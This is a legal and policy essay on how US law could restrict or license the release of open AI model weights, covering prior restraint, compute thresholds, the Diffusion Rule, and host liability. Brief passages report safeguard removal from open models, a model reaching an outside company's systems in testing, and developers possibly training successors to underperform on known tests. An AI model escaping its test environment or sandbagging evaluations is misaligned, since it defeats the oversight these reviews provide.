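A fixed deadline for government review risks letting a model be released before testing is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if it misses the deadline. The institute points out that the framework's effectiveness depends on CAISI's capacity. A late test still has some use for a closed model, but with open weights, even a brief staff shortage at CAISI could lead to a permanent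 release. A better rule would let the regulator ask a judge for a short extension, with reasons.

*Freedman* also requires a prompt decision by a court, but an ordinary lawsuit against a federal agency can take years. Even a six-month wait would make a ruling of little use to the developer, because its model might by then be behind its rivals. Congress would need to set a deadline for the court, as it has in some other statutes, and arrange for a judge to see classified test results.

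Lastly, the licence needs criteria that limit officials' discretion. A standard of "unacceptable risk" alone would invite a challenge under *Lakewood*. A published list of tests, with a pass mark and a comparison against models that people can already download, would be much easier to defend.

#### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

Anthropic's draft bill fits *Freedman* better than the other proposals, though safety advocates attacked it as too weak. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to prove its case, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Hashim objects that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the judge must consider how blocking a model would harm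 the developer, users and the public, but is not instructed to consider the harm of releasing it.

Calvin's criticism is fair, and Congress could add the missing instruction without constitutional difficulty. But part of what Hashim dislikes may be unavoidable. If weights are speech, the government will probably have to carry the burden in court whatever the statute says. The draft goes beyond what *Freedman* requires in other ways, including its high threshold for harm. According to Stanciuc, it would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, which would presumably rule out another letter like Lutnick's.

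For open weights, timing matters because a developer could release a model before the judge rules. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but a developer can upload a model in an afternoon. Unless the draft is combined with advance notice and a temporary hold, Commerce could win its case after thousands of people had downloaded the files. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the provisions on state law, and its head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

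### When a safety standard becomes a ban

A law can end open release without mentioning open weights. Suppose a regulator required every advanced model to keep refusing requests for help with pathogens, even when a skilled person tried to remove its safeguards. A closed developer could comply by blocking that person's account, but an open developer usually could not, because people can run its model without an account. Open developers would usually also be unable to comply with a rule requiring them to monitor misuse or be able to shut down their models.

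Masnick (2026) expresses this fear in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, whose full headline accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. The headline exaggerates, because a test of dangerous abilities would not restrict harmless open models. But Masnick is basically right that a condition no open model can satisfy is a ban, even if it is called something else.

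MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a mandatory review is ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail, including open ones. He gives the example of Meta, which disclosed that its closed Muse Spark 1.1 had reached an outside company's systems during testing, and which planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He says it would make no sense to test version 1.2 less strictly because more people could have it. He also addresses the objection that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. He replies that people can sometimes strip them from closed models too, by fine-tuning or distillation.

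MacCarthy is right about Muse Spark, but his reply on safeguards is less convincing. The developer of a closed model can watch for harmful fine-tuning and stop offering it, so open models are more exposed. He cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. Reviewers should therefore test the model as an attacker would run it. An open model could pass such a test if it had never learned the dangerous material well, which gives its developer a goal to work toward.

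If weights are speech, a court would probably care whether a licensing standard rejects every open model simply for being open. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri town's ban on nearly all signs at people's homes, although the town wanted only to reduce clutter. The Court worried that the ban closed off an entire medium. A standard that every open model fails would do much the same, but one that rejects a bioweapons model and allows a translation model would leave the medium open.

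FRONTIER's July text could produce the same result through the incentives it gives assessors. An assessor can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards against catastrophe, unless it warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This is a reasonable way to discourage lazy testing, but it also gives a cautious assessor a reason to turn away open models, because it cannot foresee what will happen to them after release. The developer would then have to find an assessor willing to take the risk, and would have no official refusal to appeal. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring that assessors be judged on what they could have known at release.

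The July definition of catastrophic risk has a related problem. It excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). An American developer might therefore get no credit for showing that Kimi K3 already gives the same answer, even though a court would want to know that when deciding whether the ban prevents any real harm.

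### What the states can do

California came closest to enacting its own ban. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The original developer would also have had to guard against risks from copies with modest fine-tuning. Developers of open models feared being held responsible for changes they could not control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it targeted the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

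California then chose a disclosure law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It makes developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to refuse a release. New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would remove the ban and bring the act close to SB 53.

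The basic duties in SB 53 and RAISE have no revenue minimum, whereas the June 2026 federal draft that preceded FRONTIER applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded nonprofit that published a very large open model would have to report to the states but would have no duties under that draft.

A state that wanted to go further would face a constitutional limit on interfering with trade between states, though that limit is looser than it used to seem. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. It let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. But the farmers could keep selling that pork in other states, and a state still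 may not directly control deals that take place wholly outside it.

California could probably forbid a California company from uploading dangerous weights, even though this would deprive the whole country of the model. It would have more trouble with a Texas company whose only connection to California was that Californians could download the file. New Jersey's gun-file law avoids part of this problem by covering files sent to people in the state. A similar law for weights would be more likely to survive in court but would achieve little, because a New Jersey resident could get the same files from someone in Pennsylvania. The First Amendment also binds the states, so a state licensing law would need the same safeguards as a federal one.

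Congress can also preempt state law. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would override SB 53 and RAISE and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. The July version of FRONTIER would also have displaced such laws, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

### A safe harbour for open releases

Congress could instead reward developers for releasing models carefully. The leading laboratories have asked for protection from antitrust law, which often restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.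 The institute hopes that regular American releases would win back developers who now start with Qwen or DeepSeek.

This arrangement avoids most of the trouble with prior restraint. A laboratory that disliked the terms could refuse them and remain subject to ordinary antitrust law, and one whose model failed the evaluation would lose nothing it had before. A laboratory might still object that if publishing weights is speech, so is declining to publish them, and that the government is using a benefit to make it speak. The objection would probably fail, since the promise is closely connected to the benefit and no laboratory has to accept either.

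The proposal would mainly change the behaviour of closed laboratories. It offers less to a company such as Amazon, which already publishes weights and may care more about lawsuits over what other people do with them. Congress could design a different safe harbour for that company, under which a developer that passed an independent test and published the results would not be liable for other people's later modifications. This would directly address the worry about SAFE. However, the Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop of the framework it examines, so a sensible version would withdraw the protection from a developer that hid a known danger.

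Neither kind of safe harbour can stop a developer that does not want the benefit. Moonshot has no use for an American antitrust exemption, and an American start-up with few assets may not worry much about being sued. To stop a developer determined to publish a model that helps people make biological weapons, the government would still need the power to get a court order before the upload.

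## Whether a ruling on one model can bind its successors

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3. If a government had spent those 100 days winning an order against K3, it would then have had to ask whether the order settled any legal questions about K3.1 Pro.

People who say a ban would "set a precedent" may mean a court ruling, an agency order or a rule. A court ruling binds lower courts when a later case raises the same legal question. An agency order binds the people it names. A rule, whether Congress or an agency writes it, covers a class of models in advance, including models nobody has built. Only a rule can forbid a future release without a new decision, but its drafters have to describe models they have never seen.

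### What a court ruling settles

Suppose the government wins a case about K3's weights in the Ninth Circuit. If the court holds that weights are not speech, trial judges in the western states must follow that holding in a later case about K3.1 Pro. But K3's danger is a fact about that model, so the government would have to prove separately that K3.1 Pro is dangerous.

An injunction is narrower still. Under the federal rules of procedure, it binds only the parties, their agents and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, and it must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. In *NLRB v. Express Publishing* (1941), the Supreme Court let judges forbid conduct that resembles what the government has proved, but not every future violation of the same statute. An order against K3 "in any compressed form" would probably survive, but one against any future Moonshot model that threatens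 national security probably would not.

Developers face a similar limit when they win. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people other than the plaintiffs. If Amazon won an injunction against a ban on publishing weights, the government might keep enforcing the ban against Meta until an appeals court settled the law. A judge might avoid this by setting aside the whole regulation, a remedy that *CASA* left open.

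### What an agency order settles

*SEC v. Chenery* established that agencies can make policy by deciding individual cases. The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing the company's reorganisation. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other preferred shareholders. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected that decision because the SEC had relied on old court rulings that did not support it, and a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The SEC then reached the same result by relying on its own experience with reorganisations. The Court upheld that decision in 1947, although no rule had forbidden the purchases when the managers made them.

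A regulator could block one model for a reason it had never announced and cite that decision when the next model came along, but it could not treat the decision as a regulation binding later models. *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969) illustrates this limit. In an earlier case about an underwear company, the National Labor Relations Board had announced that employers must give unions a list of workers' names and addresses before a workplace election. It applied the requirement only to later elections, not to the underwear company. The board then demanded a list from Wyman-Gordon, a Massachusetts manufacturer. Six justices thought the board had created the requirement without following the procedure for making rules. Wyman-Gordon still lost because, according to the leading opinion, the board had also ordered it to produce the list in its own case.

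If an agency ordered Moonshot not to publish K3 "or any comparable model", other developers would know what to expect, but the agency would need a new order to stop any of them. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, for example, covered two named models from one company.

*Wyman-Gordon* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS is mostly exempt from that Act, so it could quickly follow a letter about one model with a rule about a class of models. A new regulator like those the pending bills propose would have to follow the ordinary procedure unless Congress exempted it.

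#### What an agency must show to extend an order

An agency under ordinary review can reuse its reasoning about K3, but it has to connect that reasoning to K3.1 Pro. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside the repeal of a car safety rule because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. The Court required a rational connection between the facts an agency finds and the choice it makes. For K3.1 Pro, the agency would probably need new test results or a good reason to think the old ones still apply. The old results would be fairly persuasive if Moonshot had only compressed K3, but if it had trained a new model from scratch, they would show little beyond what the company was able to build in July.

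The agency must also treat similar models alike or explain why it hasn't. If it blocked K3 and then allowed an American model with the same scores, Moonshot's American hosts would ask why. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. It must give a fuller explanation when it contradicts its own earlier findings or upsets plans that people made in reliance on the old policy. A company that had spent a year training a model for open release would claim such reliance.

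### Five ways to describe a future model

A rule that covers a class of models avoids the need for a new order for each model, but it is easier to challenge as vague. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. Courts tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation than in criminal law, and they are strictest when a law may restrict speech.

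In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision that made judges imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and guess how risky it was. The Court added that it had no general objection to judging whether someone's actual conduct created a substantial risk. A law on model weights is therefore safer if it depends on what a finished model did in a test than if it depends on what models of that kind would typically do.

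#### By name and version

A ban on "Kimi K3" is hard to call vague, but the model's developer, Moonshot, can escape it by releasing K3.1 Pro. Anyone else might escape it by renaming a copy of K3, unless the law identifies specific files. The law could list the files' cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash.

Adding "and its derivatives" would cover renamed copies, but also a version of K3 that somebody had retrained for translation and stripped of its hacking ability. A court might then ask how much retraining turns a derivative into a new model.

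#### By developer

Congress covered future products this way in the TikTok law. The law named ByteDance and TikTok and extended to their subsidiaries and successor companies, which is why ByteDance's video editor CapCut went offline in the United States with TikTok in January 2025. A similar law naming Moonshot would cover K4 without anyone having to test the model.

A law banning Moonshot's future models would cover even a harmless speech-recognition model, but would miss a dangerous model from engineers who had left to start their own company, or a derivative published by a stranger. Vagueness would be only a minor problem if the law specified how much ownership makes one company part of another. If Moonshot had an American subsidiary, the subsidiary might invoke the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial. The D.C. Circuit rejected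 that argument in 2018 from Kaspersky, whose software Congress had barred federal agencies from using, and in 2024 from TikTok.

#### By training compute

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, included a formula for this. For a simple network, running each piece of training data through the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how the weights should change takes about four more. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

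Suppose a law forbids publishing the weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Model A has 300 billion weights and learns from 60 trillion tokens (word fragments). At six operations per weight per token, its training takes 1.08 × 10^26 operations, so its developer may not publish it. A year later, with better data and methods, the developer trains Model B, which has 200 billion weights, learns from 45 trillion tokens and matches A on every test of hacking and biology. Its training takes 5.4 × 10^25 operations, half as many as A's, so the developer may publish it.

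Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25. But according to Perkins Coie, 10^26 was roughly double the compute of the largest models of January 2025, so the lower threshold would be at about the level of models that are now two years old.

BIS anticipated that a developer might make B with less computing by training it on A's answers. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the Diffusion Rule also counted the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the rule added the operations used to train that other model. If 15% of B's training used A's unpublished answers, B's count would rise to at least 1.62 × 10^26, and the ban would cover B. If the share were 9%, the count would stay at 5.4 × 10^25. A regulator would have to know whether the share exceeded 10%, and the argument over how Moonshot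 trained K3 shows how hard that is to establish from outside.

A compute threshold is fairly safe from a vagueness challenge if the law specifies what to count. But like a limit on model size, it would cover an inefficient, mediocre model and miss an efficient, dangerous one.

#### By tested capability

A ban on any model that shows dangerous ability on a given test would cover B as well as A, but would still allow the release of a large model that is harmless. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, a tiered system in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety.

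The drafters still have to define what counts as passing. A ban might cover any model that can complete the 32-step simulated attack that the British and American testers used. K3 completed it once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, a one-try test would miss it 90% of the time, while a ten-try test would catch it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). If the law covers only models "capable of completing" the attack, without further detail, officials must choose the number of tries, which can decide the result. Vagueness doctrine exists to limit this sort of discretion. A published protocol with a fixed number of attempts, time limit and budget would solve most of the problem.

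A successor could still escape the ruling. Its developer might train it to do badly on the known tests, or users might find a better way to prompt it a month after release. If testers publish a fixed test to satisfy the courts, it will gradually become less useful because developers can prepare for it. Congress could let a regulator replace the tests regularly, as long as developers learned the pass mark before they submitted a model.

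#### By comparison with models already public

A law could instead forbid publishing a model that is substantially more dangerous than any that people can already download. Applying that standard would require estimating how much harm the ban prevents, which a court reviewing a speech restriction would want to know.

Successors would gradually escape a ban that compared each new model with the best public one. If each release may be slightly more capable than the last, ten small steps can add up to a large one that nobody approved. Foreign releases would also loosen the ban. When the Beijing company Moonshot released K3, which Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described as feeling like the start of a new era, it raised the level of the best public model. An American ban of this kind would have allowed more capable models from that day.

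The law also has to specify a measure for comparing models. K3's rank in July depended on the index, and a developer facing a fine would want to know which one the regulator was using. The law would be much clearer if it based the comparison on specific dangerous abilities and identified for developers the public model that was the current benchmark.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has written a class of future model weights into law only once, in the Diffusion Rule, which defined the class using a compute threshold and a comparison. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, without first seeking comments. Most of the rule concerned chips, but a new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting these weights to any destination would require a licence. BIS would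 presume against granting one unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories. Companies headquartered in those places could also use an exemption if they stored the weights securely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed no existing model had reached its compute threshold. It chose that level because controls on weaker models, which were already on servers around the world, would be pointless, and because government experts expected the next generation of models to "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities. BIS called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time.

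Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained in other countries on chips subject to American export law. Since nearly all advanced chips were, Gibson Dunn said the claim had "breathtaking scope" and doubted that BIS could enforce it.

#### Why the rule left out open weights

BIS gave several reasons for not controlling open models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, it judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models, and it thought the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks. The benefits it saw were that small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, governments could examine the models for themselves, and small companies could build products, such as translation software, that the large laboratories had no expertise in.

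These reasons are hard to reconcile with BIS's case for controlling closed weights. It wanted strict licensing because a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights even once might keep the model's abilities forever, yet any such group can download published weights. BIS could defend treating open weights differently only because it judged that open models were weaker and that the benefits of openness were large. It qualified both judgments with words such as "currently" and "for now". A future administration could reverse them without contradicting the rule, but it would need to show what had changed.

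The best open model also determined which closed models needed a licence. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one available free. To give developers certainty, BIS did not let the threshold fall when training methods improved, so it could only rise, or "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* put it. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, American companies could have exported the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a licence.

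A developer could consult guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify its model. These options would have answered much of the vagueness objection if the agencies had kept up with new releases.

#### A derivative tested against the allowance

BIS did not want to penalise companies for adapting open models, so it also exempted the weights of a published model that a company had fine-tuned and kept closed, as long as the extra training was small enough.

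Lawyers disagreed about how small the allowance was. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) gave it as 10^25 operations or 10% of the training, whichever was higher. The control list in the Federal Register sets it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25%, while the explanation at the front of the same document gives 2 × 10^25 or 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) warned when it posted an advance copy of the rule that the Federal Register version would control if the two differed, so WilmerHale's figures are not the law. The official text also leaves open what the 25% is a share of. Perkins Coie read it as a share of the total training operations, and ArentFox Schiff as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open model.

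These differences can change the outcome of a case. Suppose a company further trains the most advanced open model and keeps the new weights private. Suppose also that the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and that nobody could have matched it with fewer. The allowance is a quarter of the new total on Perkins Coie's reading, 3 × 10^25 operations on ArentFox Schiff's, and 1.2 × 10^25 on WilmerHale's figures.

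| Extra training | New total | Perkins Coie | ArentFox Schiff | WilmerHale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt | Licence needed |
| 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.55 × 10^26 | Exempt | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Two competent law firms could have given opposite answers to the company that added 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A court would probably not have struck down the whole rule over this ambiguity, since most cases were clear and BIS would classify a model on request. The same ambiguity would be much more serious in a criminal ban on publishing weights.

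If the company had published its derivative instead, the Diffusion Rule would not have controlled it. A ban on open release that borrowed the allowance would also have to deal with developers using it repeatedly. If each round of training may make up a quarter of the new total, compute can grow by a third each round, and three published rounds would take the model from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to about 2.8 × 10^26. The law could prevent this by counting from the first model in the chain, although a later developer may not know about all the earlier training. The EU also uses a share of training compute, but to help decide who is responsible for a modified model.

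More importantly, compute is a poor indicator of whether a derivative is dangerous. Arditi's small edit to the weights could switch off a model's refusals and would fit within any of these allowances.

#### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Kessler told BIS staff not to enforce it, and the department promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). In July 2026, the Federal Register's entry for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still pointed to an agenda item titled "Rescinding". No court ever ruled on 4E091, so the rule can serve as a drafting template but not as legal precedent. It also shows that an agency can abandon a rule covering a class of models as quickly as an order against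 a single model.

### Drugs and drones

Drug law already covers successors to banned substances, because chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result as something new. A 1986 US law treats a substance meant for human consumption as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to a listed one and it has, or the seller claims it has, a similar or stronger effect. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about a supplier of synthetic stimulants called "bath salts", the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the seller knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it similar to a controlled drug. The defendant had argued that the law was vague, and the Court replied that requiring knowledge reduces that problem.

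Congress could apply the same knowledge requirement to model weights. This would protect a student who uploaded a derivative without realising what it could do, but not a laboratory that knew from its own test results what its model could do.

The similarity test works poorly for language models. Chemists can compare the structures of two molecules, but many language models share much the same architecture, so a structural test would catch harmless and dangerous models alike. Comparing weights is also unreliable, because a developer who trains the same design twice from different random starting points gets different weights but may get nearly identical abilities. A derivative with its safeguards removed also behaves very differently from the original, even though its weights are almost the same. The remaining option is to compare the models' effects, which means testing their capabilities.

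Congress went further in 2025 and permanently banned a family of fentanyl-related substances. It defined the family by the changes a chemist might make to the fentanyl molecule, so the ban covers compounds that nobody has made. Nobody can yet write a comparable formula for the weights of a dangerous model. A ruling on similarity would also come too late. Police can seize a batch of pills after the first sale, and prosecutors can argue about similarity at the trial, but by the time a jury decided that two models were similar, people would have copied the second one all over the world.

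Devices that send radio signals, including drones, generally need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before companies can sell them in the United States. In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New foreign models could no longer get authorisation unless the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security cleared them. Companies could keep selling models that were already authorised, and owners could keep flying them. The rule depended on where a company made a drone, so the FCC did not have to test each successor or compare it with an earlier model.

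A rule like this for Chinese weights would be clear, and the government would not have to pursue copies of K3. But the exemption for old drones shrinks as approved drones crash or wear out, while K3's weights do not wear out and people can keep improving them until they approach the banned successor. The FCC could also use an existing approval system, and customs officers can stop a crate of drones at a port. Uploading a file requires no federal approval, so Congress would first have to create an approval system. If weights are speech, that system would be a prior restraint, unlike drone approvals.

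### Evidence about models that nobody has built

Any rule covering a class of models rests on a prediction. A legislature may act on a reasonable guess if weights are not speech, but the government needs more evidence if they are. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, a dispute over whether cable companies had to carry local television stations, shows what intermediate scrutiny requires. In 1994 the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could act on predictions about the television market but sent the case back for more evidence. In 1997, with tens of thousands of pages in the record, it upheld the law five to four.

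Under strict scrutiny, the government needs stronger evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited studies linking violent video games to aggression to defend its ban on selling the games to children. The Court found that the studies showed correlation, not causation, and said that the state bore the risk of uncertainty. Courts defer more to the government's predictions about national security, as they did in *Holder*, but they still examine the law.

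In July 2024 the NTIA argued that a ban on releasing weights would limit what evidence could be gathered. That argument has weakened, because laboratories and government testers can now measure dangerous abilities before release. It still applies to effects that appear only after release, such as what thousands of people do when they modify a model, or how much defenders benefit.

The government's best evidence about future open models may come from today's closed ones. AISI found that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If that lag holds, officials who see a closed model complete a dangerous task can reasonably expect an open model to do so within months.

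The forecast relies on an average lag, which could grow if chip controls slow Chinese laboratories. The lag also measures ability, whereas a ban has to prevent harm. For hacking, there is now some evidence that ability can lead directly to harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but Firefox had not yet sent them to users. This is much better evidence than a high score on a general index. Even so, software companies might respond by shipping fixes faster, and a court would ask whether the next model adds anything to what GLM-5.3 already lets attackers do.

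Evidence of this kind could probably support a rule that developers must submit any model above a certain level for testing and wait a few weeks for the result, because the burden is modest and the trend gives officials good reason to check. The evidence is much weaker support for refusing permission to release an untested model. Test results for that model will be available by the time its developer wants to publish it, and a court applying either speech test would want to see them.

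Evidence about the trend also needs updating. When BIS assessed open models in January 2025, it assumed that they lagged well behind closed models and that none had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Congress wrote similar findings into a statute, the law would still depend on them years later. Congress could instead make a class rule expire unless the regulator repeated its tests each year and published new findings, which would also give developers a recent decision to challenge.

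## How far a ban could reach hosts, clouds and downloads

Moonshot is in Beijing and has already published K3's weights, so American officials would have to direct any order against the model at someone else. They could target Hugging Face, which stores the weights, the internet providers that carry them, the companies that run the model, or people who keep a copy at home. Orders work best where a few companies handle the file and know what it is, so hosts such as Hugging Face are the easiest target.

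### Hosts and Section 230

Hugging Face can delete K3 without affecting any other model. It would have to look beyond Moonshot's own page, because users have posted copies under their own accounts. Exact copies are easy to find, since their hashes match. Somebody would have to judge altered copies case by case.

A host's usual defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of material supplied by someone else. If criminals attacked a hospital with a derivative of K3 and the hospital sued Hugging Face for hosting it, Section 230 would probably defeat the claim. It also overrides inconsistent state laws, including criminal ones, so a state would have difficulty fining hosts for their users' uploads. Both results assume that weights count as "information" under the statute. They probably do, even if they are not speech,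 because information does not obviously have to convey a message.

Section 230 protects hosts much less against the federal government. It does not affect federal criminal law, so Congress could make hosting certain weights a crime, and a wilful breach of sanctions is already one. Section 230 may still block civil enforcement. In 2024 a federal judge in Brooklyn relied on it to dismiss the Justice Department's civil suit against eBay over illegal pesticides and emissions-cheating devices that other people had sold on the site. A statute that imposed civil fines on hosts of weights should therefore state that it applies despite Section 230.

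The TikTok law shows how Congress might write such a fine. It made app stores and hosting companies liable for up to $5,000 for each American user they helped to reach the app, and it did not penalize the users. At that rate, a host that let 10,000 Americans download K3 would owe up to $50 million. Apple and Google removed TikTok in January 2025, then restored it in February after the Justice Department assured them that it would not enforce the law. Large hosts will generally comply if they expect the government to collect the fines.

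Foreign hosts are harder to reach. K3's model card, the page that describes the model, links to ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China. European hosts have their own takedown duties. American authorities have sometimes seized foreign sites' .com addresses through the Virginia company that manages them, but they cannot seize .cn addresses this way. An American court might still forbid people to link to such a site, as the Second Circuit did in *Corley*.

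### Pressure without an order

Officials may not need an order, because a phone call can be enough, especially to a company that wants government licences or contracts.

The Supreme Court limited this tactic in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, had urged them to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The association alleged that she also privately told executives at Lloyd's of London she would be less interested in their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it to suppress someone else's speech.

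If a Commerce official told Hugging Face to expect close attention to its export paperwork for as long as K3 stayed up, that would closely resemble what the association accused Vullo of doing. The State Department's 8 July warning to American companies about Chinese models, reported in Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*, looks more like lawful persuasion. The same article describes congressional investigations of Airbnb and the coding company Cursor over their use of Chinese AI, which are harder to classify. A committee can demand documents but cannot revoke a licence, and in *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023) the Ninth Circuit found no coercion when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon to complain about a book on COVID-19.

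*Vullo* may be of little use in practice, though. It protects speech, so a court that thought weights were not speech might not apply it. Users who lost access to K3 would have to show that Hugging Face removed it because of the government rather than for its own reasons. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about pressure on social media companies, lost because they lacked that sort of proof. Hugging Face would have a better case but might choose not to sue. On remand in 2025, the Second Circuit gave Vullo herself immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

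### Copies that no host controls

A mirror is a copy on another server, and whoever runs that server can delete it. On a peer-to-peer network such as BitTorrent, no single operator can delete the file, because users download pieces of it from each other and usually pass pieces on. The file stays available as long as enough people somewhere keep sharing it.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the copies kept circulating, and that July it published the next version openly. Meta had wanted to restrict the first model and could invoke copyright law, whereas a government acting against K3 would face a publisher that wants people to have the file.

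Suing people who share files has a poor record too. American record companies sued or threatened about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008 without ending music piracy. Lawsuits might work better against people sharing a model as large as K3, because there would be fewer of them to sue. Millions of people might want a song, but few have any use for a file that size.

### Internet providers and the *Pappert* case

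If the host is abroad and will not cooperate, the government could tell American internet providers to block it. Pennsylvania tried this in 2002 with child pornography, which has no constitutional protection. Its Internet Child Pornography Act required providers to remove or disable access to such material "residing on or accessible through" their services once the state attorney general notified them. It was the first state law to threaten providers with criminal penalties for material they merely carried. The attorney general's office sought a court order only once and otherwise sent what it called informal notices.

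The providers had two practical ways to comply. They could block a site's numerical address, which also blocked every other site at that address, or its domain name, which blocked every page under that name. One notice led Epix, a small provider, to cut off more than 15,000 other sites. Verizon blocked hundreds of thousands of sites, including a geological survey's, when it tried to block a single sub-page of Terra.es, a Spanish online community.

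In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), the federal trial judge Jan DuBois found that internet providers had blocked more than 1,190,000 innocent sites to block fewer than 400 with child pornography. The state argued that the providers had chosen crude methods on their own. DuBois replied that they had chosen reasonably from the methods available, so the law was responsible for the result. He held that the law failed even intermediate scrutiny, since users could get around the blocks with proxy services and the state had no evidence that the law had reduced child abuse.

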